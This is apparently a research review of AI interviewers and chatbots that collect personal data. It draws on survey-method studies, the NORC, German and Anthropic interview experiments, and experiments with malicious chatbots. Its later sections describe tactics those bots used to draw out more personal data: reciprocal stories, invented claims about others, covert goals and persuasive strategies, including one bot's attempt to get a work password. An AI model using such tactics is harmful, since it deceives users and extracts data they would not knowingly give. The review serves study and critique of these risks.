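An AI interviewer that uses one model and one set of instructions resembles the case in the bottom row of the table. It may vary the wording of its questions between conversations, as human interviewers do. But if it habitually praises every personal detail, the effect is present in all the conversations and does not average out. At a ρ of 0.02, even Anthropic's 80,508 interviews would have an effective sample of just under 50.

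Nobody knows the right ρ for such a system, and 0.02 is only a typical figure for people. It can't be estimated from a single interviewer's data, because b is the same in every conversation. Estimating it requires several interviewers and, ideally, random assignment. *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* covered nine surveys and found that even the usual 30 to 40 interviewers were too few for stable estimates. Researchers could compare several models and prompts, but models trained on similar text may share habits that would not show up as differences between them.

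The calculation concerns averages. A comparison between nurses and teachers can still be accurate if a model makes everyone sound happier by the same amount, but not if it affects the two groups differently, as the British findings on education suggest an interviewer can. Limits on pushing should also take into account that a pushy model bothers every user, whereas a call centre's pushiest interviewer bothers only the people on their own list.

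### Telling a machine

Survey researchers used computers to ask sensitive questions long before language models existed. In audio computer-assisted self-interviewing, respondents listen to recorded questions and enter their answers themselves. In *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?*, Lind and colleagues (2013) compared this method with face-to-face interviews and other methods in a laboratory experiment with 235 people. On ten questions, answers differed between the computer and face-to-face interviews, and people generally disclosed more to the computer. Both used the same interviewer's voice, so the voice cannot explain the difference.

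People may hold back from some interviewers because they fear judgement. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) tested this with SimSensei, an animated character that interviewed people aloud about their health. It used a prepared set of questions and reactions, so it was far more limited than a current language model. The experimenters told some participants that a computer ran the character and others that a person controlled it from the next room. In each group, some participants talked to an automated version and others to one with a hidden human operator.

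Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of negative evaluation than those who believed a person was controlling it (an average of 16.5 against 18.6). They also scored lower on a measure of impression management (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a person was actually controlling it made no difference to either score.

These scores came from questionnaires after the interview, and measured how inclined people were to be open rather than what they disclosed. The researchers kept only 154 of the 239 people they recruited. They dropped anyone who gave the wrong answer about who controlled the character, and removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. But *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) cites another experiment, from 2014, with a similar result: people disclosed more personal details when they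 thought the virtual interviewer was automated.

Respondents often give similar reasons. *Perceptions of Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interviewing (ACASI) among Women* quotes participants in an HIV programme. One said that people would be "more open to a machine before they be comfortable with somebody real". Another liked that nobody knew exactly what she was entering. That was true while she typed, but researchers collect such answers to read later.

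People do not always answer a computer more truthfully than an interviewer. Participants in *Interviewing adolescent girls about sexual and reproductive health*, a Zambian study, doubted that girls would necessarily be more truthful when left alone with the questions. Some girls may have struggled with the tablet or the language and avoided asking for help because they feared seeming slow. In a Zimbabwean study that the Zambian researchers cite, adolescents admitted to answering questions they did not understand because they were embarrassed to ask, and those answers were less useful than missing ones would have been.

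Giving the computer a face may also bring back some of people's wish to impress. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* describes an experiment by Sproull and colleagues in which a human-like interface drew more socially desirable answers than a text one, but adds that other researchers found little support for this. Gratch and colleagues cite work by Vardoulakis in which, over repeated use, such answers became more common with a virtual human and less common with a text system. A first conversation may therefore be a poor guide to how people treat an agent they use every week.

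### Does rapport help?

Rapport is the feeling of ease and connection between two people in conversation. Lucas and colleagues studied whether it increases disclosure beyond what anonymity achieves. Their participants were National Guard members who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. Soldiers have reason to hide symptoms of post-traumatic stress, because their answers on the official health form go into their military records and may affect their careers.

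The soldiers answered three questions about symptoms on the official form, on an anonymous computer version, and in conversation with a virtual interviewer that nodded, expressed sympathy and asked follow-up questions. The 24 with complete data reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous version and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer.

But the virtual interviewer had worded its questions differently, asking "Can you tell me about any bad dreams" where the form asked for a yes or no. In a second study, with 126 service members and veterans, the researchers used the interviewer's wording on the anonymous form too. The gap shrank to 1.21 symptoms against 1.05 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It was clear among people with milder symptoms on a separate questionnaire (0.53 against 0.17) but disappeared among those with more severe symptoms.

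Lucas and colleagues conclude that rapport itself leads people to disclose more. Their experiments don't establish this, because none of them tested a virtual interviewer that was anonymous but cold. Speaking may encourage people to say more than ticking a box does, whatever the interviewer's manner. In both studies, every participant also completed the anonymous form first, so they had already had time to think about their symptoms. The extra symptoms they reported to the interviewer may well have been real, but nobody checked them against a clinical diagnosis.

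Other studies the paper cites come closer to isolating rapport. Virtual interviewers that nodded or murmured agreement at suitable moments created stronger feelings of rapport than ones that did so at random. In a 1983 study of human conversation by Miller and colleagues, attentive listeners who asked more follow-up questions drew greater disclosure from reticent people. Rapport probably helps, but the size of its effect is uncertain, because the telephone interviewers with higher cooperation rates were no friendlier than the others.

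### Giving a little, asking for a lot

An agent can also encourage disclosure by revealing something first. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) found that this reciprocity and the order of the questions affected whether people revealed intimate information to a computer. In one exchange, the computer said that its users rarely needed its full speed, so it seldom reached its potential. It then asked about the person's biggest disappointment in life. Zhan and colleagues' reciprocal chatbot used a more sophisticated version of this tactic.

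*Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2026) retested these ideas with 1,276 people in Britain. Each person completed one of 27 versions of an online questionnaire with 18 personal questions, on subjects from travel to sexual partners, and could decline any question. People answered 93.9% of the questions when the easiest came first and 89.8% when the most invasive came first, a difference of about three-quarters of a question per person. An earlier study by Acquisti and colleagues found the opposite, so the best order may depend on the questions or the setting.

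Participants who read a reason for asking each question before they saw it answered 93.3% of the questions. Those who read an unrelated fact about the company instead answered 90.9%, and those who read neither answered 92.0%. The unrelated facts did not raise the response rate, which counts against the idea that any small disclosure prompts one in return, though a fact about a company is less personal than a computer's disappointments.

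The benefit of giving a reason is less certain than the paper suggests. Its significance tests imply that the unrelated facts and no statement at all had almost identical results, which doesn't fit the averages it reports, so at least one figure is probably wrong. The paper concludes that reasons work better when easy questions come first than when invasive ones do, but its confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.8 to 7.5 percentage points, which includes zero.

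Participants also answered more questions when they were told that most other people had. They answered 94.0% of the questions after reading that more than 90% of others had answered, and 89.4% after reading that most had not. The researchers had invented these claims about other people, and a commercial agent that did the same would be deceiving its users.

None of these techniques involves asking for anything twice. An agent can get users to disclose more by ordering its questions well, or by making users feel that everyone else has already answered.

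### When more disclosure is too much

More disclosure improves the data when people would otherwise hide or distort something the task requires. An unreported symptom, for instance, may go untreated. But an insurance agent that needs only income and household size has not done a better job if it puts an applicant at ease and also learns about their drinking and divorce.

Who receives the information matters as well. The soldiers in the virtual interviews were assured that their recordings would stay with the research team. If the same warm interviewer had passed their answers to the army, the extra symptoms they reported might have led to treatment or to the loss of a security clearance. Since the same answers could have had either result, we can't judge from the amount disclosed whether it was too much.

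People's willingness to talk also doesn't show that talking is safe. Themistocleous and colleagues describe experiments by John and colleagues that compared an unprofessional-looking website, which invited people to test how bad they were, with the professional-looking site of a well-known institution. People revealed more sensitive and even incriminating information to the unprofessional-looking site. Its playful appearance seems to have made them less cautious where they had more reason to be careful.

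The feeling of privacy that computers create raises a similar problem. Gratch and colleagues quote an older explanation by Weisband and Kiesler, that people have "an illusion of privacy" and feel as if their answers disappear into the machine. If someone speaks openly because there is no interviewer to disapprove of them, the computer has removed a real obstacle to honesty. But people who speak openly because they wrongly think nobody will ever read their answers may not endorse that choice once they find out.

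There is very little evidence on whether people later regret what they told these systems. Gratch and colleagues took their measurements immediately after the interview and acknowledge that the benefits may not last. Lucas and colleagues had their virtual interviewer finish with cheerful questions, such as what the person was most proud of, to improve the person's mood, but did not report whether this worked. Themistocleous and colleagues only counted answers. Moon followed people into later interactions, but to study their behaviour as consumers.

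One SimSensei user volunteered that it helped to have someone listen without judging, and another that they had shared "a lot of personal things" because no human was there to judge. These remarks suggest relief, but they come from a few people who had just finished talking. A better study would contact participants a week or two later, show them what they had said and who could read it, and offer to delete any of it. The share who accepted would directly measure over-disclosure.

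## What happens when a language model conducts the interview?

Most experiments with AI interviewers test whether follow-up questions get fuller answers from people who are willing to talk. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, ran one with 1,800 American adults for NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. Participants typed answers to questions about the country's most important problem, the economy, where they got their news and, if they worked, their job. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

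- In the control group, the chatbot asked its questions without any follow-ups.
- In the confirmation group, it sorted each answer into a category and asked whether it had understood correctly.
- In the elaboration group, it could ask for more detail, or for a clearer or more relevant answer.

The chat software allowed at most one probe per question, a limit that many survey organisations also set for human interviewers. The researchers chose this limit because earlier work suggested that too many probes lead people to leave questions unanswered.

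### Probing nearly every answer

In the elaboration group, the bot could move on after a good answer, but it probed about 98% of roughly 2,270 answers. One participant fully answered a question by naming the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* as their main news sources, and the bot still asked why they preferred them. Another said they got their news from the internet and their husband, and the bot asked in one message which websites they used and whether the husband shared articles or discussed the news with them. An insurance adviser that probed this often would follow up on almost every personal detail a user mentioned, whether or not it needed to know more.

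Barari and colleagues suggest that the bot may have recognised what each answer lacked. That is hard to establish because there were so few answers it didn't probe. On the question about the most important problem, the 24 answers it didn't probe were better on average than the rest. On the news question, it didn't probe only six answers, and these were less complete and less relevant than the rest.

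Human coders who didn't know which group an answer came from found that the probes made answers more specific and that participants more often explained their opinions. They found no improvement in relevance or completeness, though nearly all answers to the opinion questions were relevant to begin with.

To see whether the longer answers contained more information, the researchers also measured the words people used. One measure was Shannon entropy, *H = −Σ p log p*, where *p* is each distinct word's share of the answer. An answer of four different words has an entropy of 2 bits, and one of sixteen has 4. Entropy rose after probing, but it nearly always rises when an answer gets longer, even if the added words are only padding.

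Another measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares an answer with everyone else's. Its standard form is *D = Σ p log(p/q)*, where *p* is a word's share of the answer and *q* is its share of all the words in replies to that question. Unusual words raise *D*. After probing, it stayed the same or fell, which suggests people mostly added things others had already said. This isn't conclusive either, because *D* tends to fall as answers get longer. A common remark can also be new information about the person who makes it. The thousandth person to say they worry about rent adds little to a survey, but an adviser talking to that person has learned something about them.

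Probing also took up people's time, and more of them left before the end.

| Group | Completed | Dropped out | Share who dropped out | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probes | 601 | 43 | 6.7% | 3.1 minutes |
| Confirmation | 601 | 64 | 9.6% | 4.1 minutes |
| Elaboration | 601 | 88 | 12.8% | 5.9 minutes |

The paper's main text attributes the 88 dropouts to the confirmation group, but its appendix lists them under elaboration, as in the table. The appendix is probably right, because the researchers found that confirmation probes did not clearly increase dropout. Elaboration probes increased it by 2 to 3 percentage points at the first question and had no clear effect after that, possibly because people who disliked follow-ups had already left.

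Barari and colleagues recommend adding a "skip" button so that people can avoid a question without leaving the survey, which suggests the chat didn't have one. Some people may therefore have dropped out to avoid a single question. Those who finished the elaboration version rated it only slightly lower for ease and satisfaction than the control group rated theirs, but these ratings exclude the people who dropped out.

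The bot ran on a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that the chat platform's vendor had trained further on market research surveys. Current models understand answers much better, so the bot's mistakes don't reliably predict theirs. People's impatience with follow-up questions has probably changed less.

### When people confirm a wrong guess

In the confirmation group, participants nearly always accepted the category the bot had chosen. Human coders checked samples of 100 answers per question and agreed with the bot's choices less often.

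| Question | Participants who accepted the bot's category | Cases where most coders agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 95.9% | 79.7% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Reasons for that view | 96.2% | 66.7% |
| Main news source | 93.0% | 60.9% |
| Occupation | 91.8% | 77.9% |

Barari and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of acquiescence, the tendency to say yes regardless of the question. Participants know better than coders what they meant, so the coders may have been wrong in some cases. But the coders judged that 10% to 40% of answers fitted none of the available categories, while participants chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time. It seems unlikely that the categories suited participants that well.

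This is further evidence against directive probes such as "So about $60,000, then?", which some users would accept even if the figure were wrong. The researchers suggest showing the bot's guess as one option in a list instead of asking for a yes or no.

### Talking, typing and dropping out

Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had language models conduct whole interviews about migration policy with people in Germany. They randomly assigned 1,039 people to speak with the interviewer, type to it, or choose between the two. Of those who could choose, 72% typed.

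People who spoke used about twice as many words as people who typed, averaging 609 against 300. In typed interviews, answers got shorter after about the tenth exchange, which the researchers see as a sign of fatigue. The spoken and typed interviews used different OpenAI models, which may explain some of the differences.

The analysis covers only 571 people. The researchers couldn't match about a quarter of participants' interviews to their survey answers, and others stopped early, especially those told to speak rather than type. Those who remained rated the interviewer as polite, clear and impartial, and most thought the conversation captured their views better than a standard questionnaire. Many would still prefer the questionnaire next time, particularly those who had typed.

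These ratings come mostly from people for whom the technology worked. Among those in the analysis, 95% had no trouble starting the interview, compared with 55% of those the researchers excluded. Fewer than 1% of participants reported offensive or otherwise inappropriate remarks, but that isn't evidence about how hard the interviewer pushed.

### One prompt, two models

Shortly before the German study began, OpenAI released GPT-5, and Wuttke and colleagues tried it in place of GPT-4o. In pre-tests, GPT-5 was a markedly worse interviewer. It strayed from the subject and asked too many follow-up questions, which made the interviews far too long. The researchers went back to GPT-4o for the typed interviews because they had already tested their prompts with it.

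Wuttke and colleagues give no counts and don't specify which version of their prompt they tried with GPT-5. A prompt rewritten for that model might have solved the problem. Still, the prompts from the main study suggest how it could arise. All versions describe asking follow-up questions as a very important task, and none sets a maximum number. A longer version tells the model to check after each answer whether it has already asked too many follow-ups on the topic, and to finish within ten minutes. The shorter version includes neither instruction, and "too many" is vague enough that two models could interpret it very differently.

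If a limit on how hard an agent pushes for information exists only in its prompt, it needs retesting whenever the model changes. Suppose an insurance company instructs its AI adviser not to press people who decline a question, and finds that the instruction works. If the company later switches to a newer model, the same instruction may no longer have the same effect, and the change would reach all its users at once.

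The NORC researchers avoided this problem by putting their cap in the chat software, so it applied regardless of what the model generated. This was easy because their survey had a fixed list of questions. In a free conversation, the software would have to recognise that "Would you say you're comfortable financially?" is another request for the income figure the user has just withheld. A developer might well use a second language model to detect this, and would then have to test that model too.

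### Anthropic's interviews

In 2025, Anthropic tested its interviewer on 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdwork platforms, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Each interview covered how the person used AI at work and lasted 10 to 15 minutes. Participants agreed to let Anthropic analyse their answers and publish the transcripts.

Afterwards, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and 99.1% said they would recommend the format. Hardly anyone who finished seems to have disliked it, but Anthropic had no comparison group with a human interviewer or without follow-ups, so the ratings can't show whether the follow-ups improved the answers. The three rating questions covered satisfaction, whether the conversation captured people's thoughts, and whether they would recommend it. They didn't cover whether people felt pressed or said more than they wanted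 to.

Anthropic surveyed more than 80,000 Claude users over one week that December and published the results in March 2026. Many began by saying they wanted AI to make them more productive. When the interviewer asked what this would make possible, they often talked about family or free time instead. Anthropic treats these later answers as people's underlying hopes, and it may be right. But the follow-up question presupposes a deeper hope, and most people could probably name one if asked. Without comparing different follow-ups, we can't tell how much the question shaped the answers.

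The follow-up also led people from work to more private matters. Participants revealed very personal things even though the study was about AI, so researchers can't assume that a mild topic will keep the answers mild. One woman said she had had no friends or family to confide in since her mother died. A graduate student had told Claude things they couldn't tell their partner, and compared this to an emotional affair.

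Anthropic removed identifying details before its researchers analysed the interviews, and checked quotations again by hand before publishing them. For interviews completed since 23 March 2026, Anthropic says in its help pages that it may also combine a person's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, or analyse their answers across several interviews. It may share data with outside researchers or journalists, depending on what participants choose during the session.

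A participant might be happy for a remark about their marriage to contribute to a statistic, but not for a journalist to read it, even without their name. They need to understand those choices before the interviewer asks about anything personal, so that they can decide what to share.

### Interviews for a job

Refusing a question can have worse consequences in a job interview than in a survey, because an applicant who declines to explain a gap in their work history may not get the job. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel studied AI voice agents that interviewed people for real jobs, which were entry-level customer service positions in the Philippines according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The experiment randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two, according to the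 review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardised test.

Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a human, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be employed after 30 days, according to the 2025 abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). The last two figures are similar, so people who started work after an AI interview were apparently about as likely to stay as those who started after a human one. These outcomes are better evidence than a word count that the interviews gathered useful information, because recruiters acted on the interviews and the researchers could follow what happened.

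Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, possibly because it was more convenient. But they were choosing who would interview them, not whether to be interviewed. Offers and retention also don't show whether the AI pressed people who avoided a question, or whether applicants felt free to avoid one. An employer could benefit from answers that applicants would rather have kept to themselves.

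Some people avoid AI job interviews. In a separate hiring experiment, *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of the applicants invited to a 30–40 minute AI interview completed it. According to the paper, applicants who complete the interview may be more interested in the job. If so, a recruiter may mistake an applicant's objection to the interviewer or the questions for a lack of interest.

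### The missing refusals

None of this research shows how often an AI interviewer asks again after someone declines. The NORC bot never asked about income, because the company that recruited the participants had already supplied that information. Wuttke and colleagues gave their interviewer no instructions for handling refusals and did not analyse its behaviour. Before the study, their assistants posed as difficult respondents, but the paper's examples are nonsense answers and sabotage. Anthropic filtered out people who didn't answer its question about concerns, so its results can't show how the interviewer treated them.

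Researchers could start with the 1,250 transcripts that Anthropic released, counting the refusals and checking what the interviewer did after each one. They might not find many, because refusals made up 0.1% of responses in the three-country experiment on "don't know" answers. At that rate, the collection would contain about 19 refusals if each interview had 15 questions. A proper test would need questions that people often decline to answer, such as what they earn, or participants who have been told to refuse.

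## How much do chatbots obtain when instructed to collect personal data?

People give chatbots personal information even when the chatbots haven't been instructed to collect it. Researchers therefore have to compare a data-seeking bot with an ordinary one to measure how much difference the instruction makes.

### What people volunteer

In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) looked for private data in 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini that users had made public through a sharing link. Using a language model to check the users' messages, they found private data in 8.1% of the conversations. Location details made up about 39% of the findings, and profile details, such as names and jobs, another 25%. Health and financial data accounted for about 4% each. The true percentage of conversations with private data is probably higher,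 because people are less likely to share their most private ones and the model missed some disclosures.

In longer conversations, most disclosures came late. The researchers examined 407 conversations that contained private data and more than about 15,000 characters of user text. They divided each user's messages into quarters and found 60% of the 1,182 disclosures in the last quarter and 12% to 15% in each of the others.

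The researchers suggest that users may become less careful as a conversation goes on, but acknowledge that the structure of the task could explain late disclosures equally well. For example, someone might first ask how to complain to a landlord and only later paste in the real letter, with names and an address. The calculation may also exaggerate how late disclosures occur, because the researchers divided each message's position by the total number of messages. If they counted from one, everything in a single-message conversation would fall in the last quarter.

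People's disclosures are spread more evenly over months of use. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examined complete ChatGPT histories donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. On average, 52.2% of a person's disclosures came in the first half of their history. Both patterns can hold because a disclosure at the end of one chat can still be early in a person's history.

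Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, partly because they used a broader definition that included habits and moods. Work and education made up a quarter of these disclosures, while identifiers such as ID numbers made up only 2%. This fits the survey in *From Awareness to Practice*, by Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, in which 267 American chatbot users were wary of sharing credit card, Social Security and phone numbers but more willing to share preferences or details of their relationships.

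Chatbots can also infer personal details that users haven't stated. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then had a language model guess each person's gender, country and age group from the rest. The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, partly because it treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man. It placed nobody aged 45 or over in the right age group. An agent that infers details this way avoids pressing the user for them, but it may record wrong ones that the user never gave and can't correct.

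### Four instructions, three models

Zhan and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, one for each combination of four instructions and three language models. The direct bots asked openly for personal data, the user-benefit bots helped first, and the reciprocal bots added empathy and stories about other people. The benign bots, the comparison group, had only a default instruction to chat with users.

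Each bot talked with 40 to 45 people, who could choose their own topics. The researchers told them only that the study was about their experience with the chatbot, and explained the study's real purpose at the end. Another language model counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from names to credit card numbers.

All three kinds of data-seeking bot obtained more personal details than the benign bots, which obtained almost nothing from most people. The table compares the four instructions. Its last column covers 40 people who, the researchers confirmed, gave false answers.

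| Instruction | Details obtained | Trust | Conversations with discomfort | People with confirmed false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fewest | Used for comparison | No figure | 3 |
| Direct | Most | Lower than benign and reciprocal | 33.6% | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most | Lower than benign | 19% | 17 |
| Reciprocal | In between | No significant difference from benign | None reported | 4 |

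The user-benefit bots and the direct bots did not differ significantly in how much personal data they obtained, although the researchers had expected the user-benefit bots to obtain the most. One reason may be that the direct bots often behaved like user-benefit bots. In 54.1% of their conversations, they dealt with the person's request before asking for personal data, without being instructed to.

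The three kinds of data-seeking bot asked for personal data about equally often, so the number of requests probably doesn't explain why the reciprocal bots obtained less. Earlier research on reciprocity might have led us to expect them to obtain more.

People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They mentioned health conditions and income less often, but the totals don't show whether people withheld this information or the bots rarely asked for it.

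According to King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), malicious chatbots can get users to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information than benign ones. The ratio is so large partly because the benign chatbots obtained so little. An increase from 0.2 details to 2.5 would give the same ratio as an increase from 2 to 25.

How much a bot asked also depended partly on the model, as it did with GPT-4o and GPT-5 as interviewers. The largest model, Llama 3 70B, obtained more personal data than the two smaller ones. It often asked several questions in quick succession, and one participant replied, "Those are a lot of questions, one at a time maybe?" Participants felt that it asked for too much, though they didn't rate it as a greater privacy risk. The smallest, Mistral 7B, usually asked for personal data in the first two or three exchanges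 and then only answered questions.

### Fewer details, but probably truer ones

Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the "clear winner", even though the reciprocal bots obtained fewer details than the other data-seeking bots. They judge the bots from the point of view of an attacker, who wants true information and an unsuspecting victim. The reciprocal bots did well on both counts. They did not differ significantly from the benign bots in how much people trusted them, whether people thought their questions were relevant and justified, or whether people admitted giving false information.

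The researchers also checked whether these admissions were honest. They took 70 people who said they had given false information and 70 who said they hadn't, and compared their conversations with their profiles on Prolific, the platform used to recruit them. Only some had mentioned a detail that could be checked, such as their age. Of the 41 such people who admitted giving false information, 40 had done so. Sixteen of those 40 had talked to a direct bot, 17 to a user-benefit bot, four to a reciprocal bot and three to a benign bot.

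These percentages show how the 40 people were spread across the bots, not how often people lied to each one. The benign figure may be too low, because the researchers had nothing to check when someone told a benign bot nothing about their age or country. The gap between the 33 people who had talked to direct or user-benefit bots and the 4 who had talked to reciprocal ones is harder to explain away, and it matches what people reported in the questionnaire.

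Some of the false answers were really refusals. One participant gave the name Josh and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons". Another asked the bot to call them Anonymous. Neither was trying to fool anyone, but an agent that stores whatever follows "My name is" would record the wrong name. As with an income guessed too low, a wrong answer can be worse than a blank, because the agent can at least detect a blank.

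The experiment doesn't show that the reciprocal bots obtained more true details in total. Suppose a direct bot obtained 20 details, a quarter of them false, and a reciprocal bot obtained 10, all true. The direct bot would have obtained more true details, 15 rather than 10, but whoever collected them wouldn't know which 15 of the 20 were true.

### When people objected

People expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct bots and a fifth of those with the user-benefit bots. Several direct bots asked participants where they lived, then asked for the specific city or area. One person said they felt as if they were "being interrogated", and another refused to name either a city or a region.

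Irrelevant questions also annoyed people. A participant who wanted advice about changing jobs expected a user-benefit bot to ask about their skills, but it asked for their name and age. They had to repeat their original question to get the conversation back to the topic.

According to Zhan and colleagues, no one reported discomfort with the reciprocal bots, but a few participants found the stories about other people inauthentic or unnecessary, and one told the bot that it didn't need the information because it was "just an AI". Most readers would call that a complaint, so the zero count depends on how the researchers classified comments.

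Most people, though, liked the reciprocal bots, and some told them a great deal. When one participant asked for honeymoon advice, the bot asked how the couple had met and whether they were planning a wedding soon. The participant replied that they had met at 16 and that their mother still opposed the relationship. The bot didn't need to know that to recommend a honeymoon, and the participant shared the mother's opinion without her having a say.

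### A form with a way out

Zhan and colleagues also compared the chatbots with a form. They recruited 50 new people and told them they could fill in personal details to personalize the chat that followed. The first screen offered two buttons, "Provide Data" and "Continue Without". Only 12 people (24%) provided anything. Four of them gave false information, including all three who filled in every field.

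Over 90% of people disclosed personal information to the chatbots. The researchers used the two bots that had obtained the most, the user-benefit and reciprocal versions of the largest model. The user-benefit bot obtained personal information from 39 of 40 people, and the reciprocal bot from 40 of 43.

The researchers picked the most successful chatbots for this comparison, which also favours the chatbots in other ways. A passing remark about a hobby counted as disclosure in a chat, whereas people given the form had to decide to hand over data. The researchers also compare the share of people who completed the whole form (6%) with the share of requests that people answered in the chats (84% and 88%). Someone who filled in 13 of the form's 15 fields would have answered 87% of its questions but would not count towards the 6%.

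The form also had a button for declining, which the chats did not. Three-quarters of people declined when it took one click, so some people in the chats might have declined too if it had been as easy. Testing this would require adding the same button to a data-seeking chatbot.

### Covert requests for particular facts

In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that tried to obtain a particular kind of information, such as financial details, while hiding that aim. In November 2024, 84 people, mostly Chinese university students, each had nine conversations about study, work or everyday life. Some talked to a bot that only asked covertly, and the others to one of six versions that also used persuasive communication strategies.

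When the bot used the strategies, 61.7% of conversations produced at least one detail of the kind it was after, compared with 20.2% when it only asked covertly. The researchers report this as a 205.4% increase. But the same passage also gives a 32.7% success rate for covert asking alone, and individual rates for the six versions that average about 57%. Those figures imply an increase of only about 75%. The strategies probably helped, but the 205.4% figure isn't reliable.

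Bots that sought authenticating information, which people use to prove who they are, obtained some in 43.7% of conversations. Bots with no particular target obtained none. Participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information, but the researchers didn't check, so an invented ID number would have counted as a success.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that users found the manipulative chatbots more empathetic and trustworthy, but their results support a narrower claim. Users trusted these bots significantly more than bots that used covert asking alone, but only when the bots were not seeking a particular kind of information. The evidence on empathy comes from participants' comments rather than a rating scale. The study also had no ordinary chatbot, so it compared trust only among bots that were secretly collecting data.

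The comments suggest how friendliness can pressure users. One participant found it "hard to refuse the chatbot due to its enthusiastic appearance". Another believed the bot was asking for more information to help them better.

One person refused to give a bot their work password because company policy forbade it. The bot accepted this at once and went back to helping with their files. The transcript contains no repeated requests, even though the bot had tried to get the password under false pretences. A rule against asking again after a refusal is useful, but it wouldn't have prevented the first request.

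### How far the results apply

Both studies paid their participants. Zhan and colleagues paid $4 for about 20 minutes and recruited only people who had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific with an approval rate of at least 98%. These people are used to answering strangers' questions and may see it as part of the job. They may also trust a university more than they would an unknown company.

On the other hand, the participants didn't need anything from the chatbot. A person looking for health insurance has more reason to answer, and to answer truthfully. The chatbots could therefore collect more or less data in real use. The differences between them are more likely to persist, because random assignment gave each chatbot a similar mix of people.

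Sample size is a bigger problem for Zhang and colleagues. They tested seven versions, each with and without a particular kind of information to obtain, so an even split would put only six people in each of the 14 groups. Each person had nine conversations, but nine conversations with one talkative person provide less evidence than one conversation each with nine people.

The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models are better at conversation, which may help them obtain more personal data, but they may also be more likely to refuse to collect it. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between a large commercial model, GPT-4o, and two open models. But GPT-4o wrote the replies in every version, and the open models only helped plan them, so this result is only weak evidence of how weaker models would do alone.

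Both studies also counted a hobby the same as a diagnosis. A bot that learned about five hobbies would score higher than one that learned about one pregnancy, although most people would be more worried about the second bot. Neither study separated the details a task required from those it didn't, so the totals measure how much users disclosed, not how much they disclosed unnecessarily.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing whether people endorsed what they had disclosed. After explaining the study's real aim, they offered to delete the data of anyone who felt uncomfortable, and nobody explicitly asked them to. This is mildly reassuring, but the offer came straight after the conversations, from university researchers who had no plans to use the information against anyone. People might have answered differently if the data had been going to an insurer or an advertiser.

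### What complaints miss

Suppose an insurance company tested Zhan and colleagues' direct and reciprocal bots on its customers and judged them by the number of complaints. If the customers behaved like the study's participants, about a third of conversations with the direct bot would include signs of discomfort, compared with almost none with the reciprocal bot. The company would drop the direct bot and might think it had solved the problem, even though customers would still tell the reciprocal bot much more than they would tell a chatbot that wasn't trying to collect their data.

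Complaints are a reasonable way to detect blunt pressure, but they miss friendly pressure. Checking for false answers would also miss it, because people gave most of their false answers to the direct and user-benefit bots. So would satisfaction scores, if friendly bots earn higher ones.

Even when people complain, they may not object to the most revealing part of the conversation. One participant told a user-benefit bot about their relationships with their siblings, including names, addresses, occupations and childhood memories. They complained that the bot then abruptly asked for their contact information.

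The lack of complaints about the reciprocal bots may mean that people didn't mind the questions. These bots stayed closer to what people wanted to talk about, and many participants enjoyed the conversation. But participants didn't know that the bots' purpose was to collect their data, so the lack of complaints is weaker evidence of consent than if they had known from the start.

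## Do findings on AI persuasion apply to disclosure?

Experiments on whether AI can change people's opinions have been far larger than those on whether it can obtain their personal information. One set of persuasion experiments had 76,977 participants, while the data-seeking chatbots in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues talked with 502 people. But the persuasion studies are useful here only if getting someone to reveal a fact resembles getting them to change their mind.

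In some ways, findings on AI persuasion don't apply to disclosure. A persuader has to change what a person thinks, and the change has to last if it is to affect a vote months later. A user who states their income has to comply only once, and may still think the agent had no business asking. If they later regret answering, they can't withdraw the information once the operator has shared it with someone else. An agent also doesn't need to make a false statement to obtain a fact, since a question such as "Roughly what do you earn?" contains no claim to fact-check.

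### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues. British adults rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The researchers compared the participants' final ratings with those of a control group.

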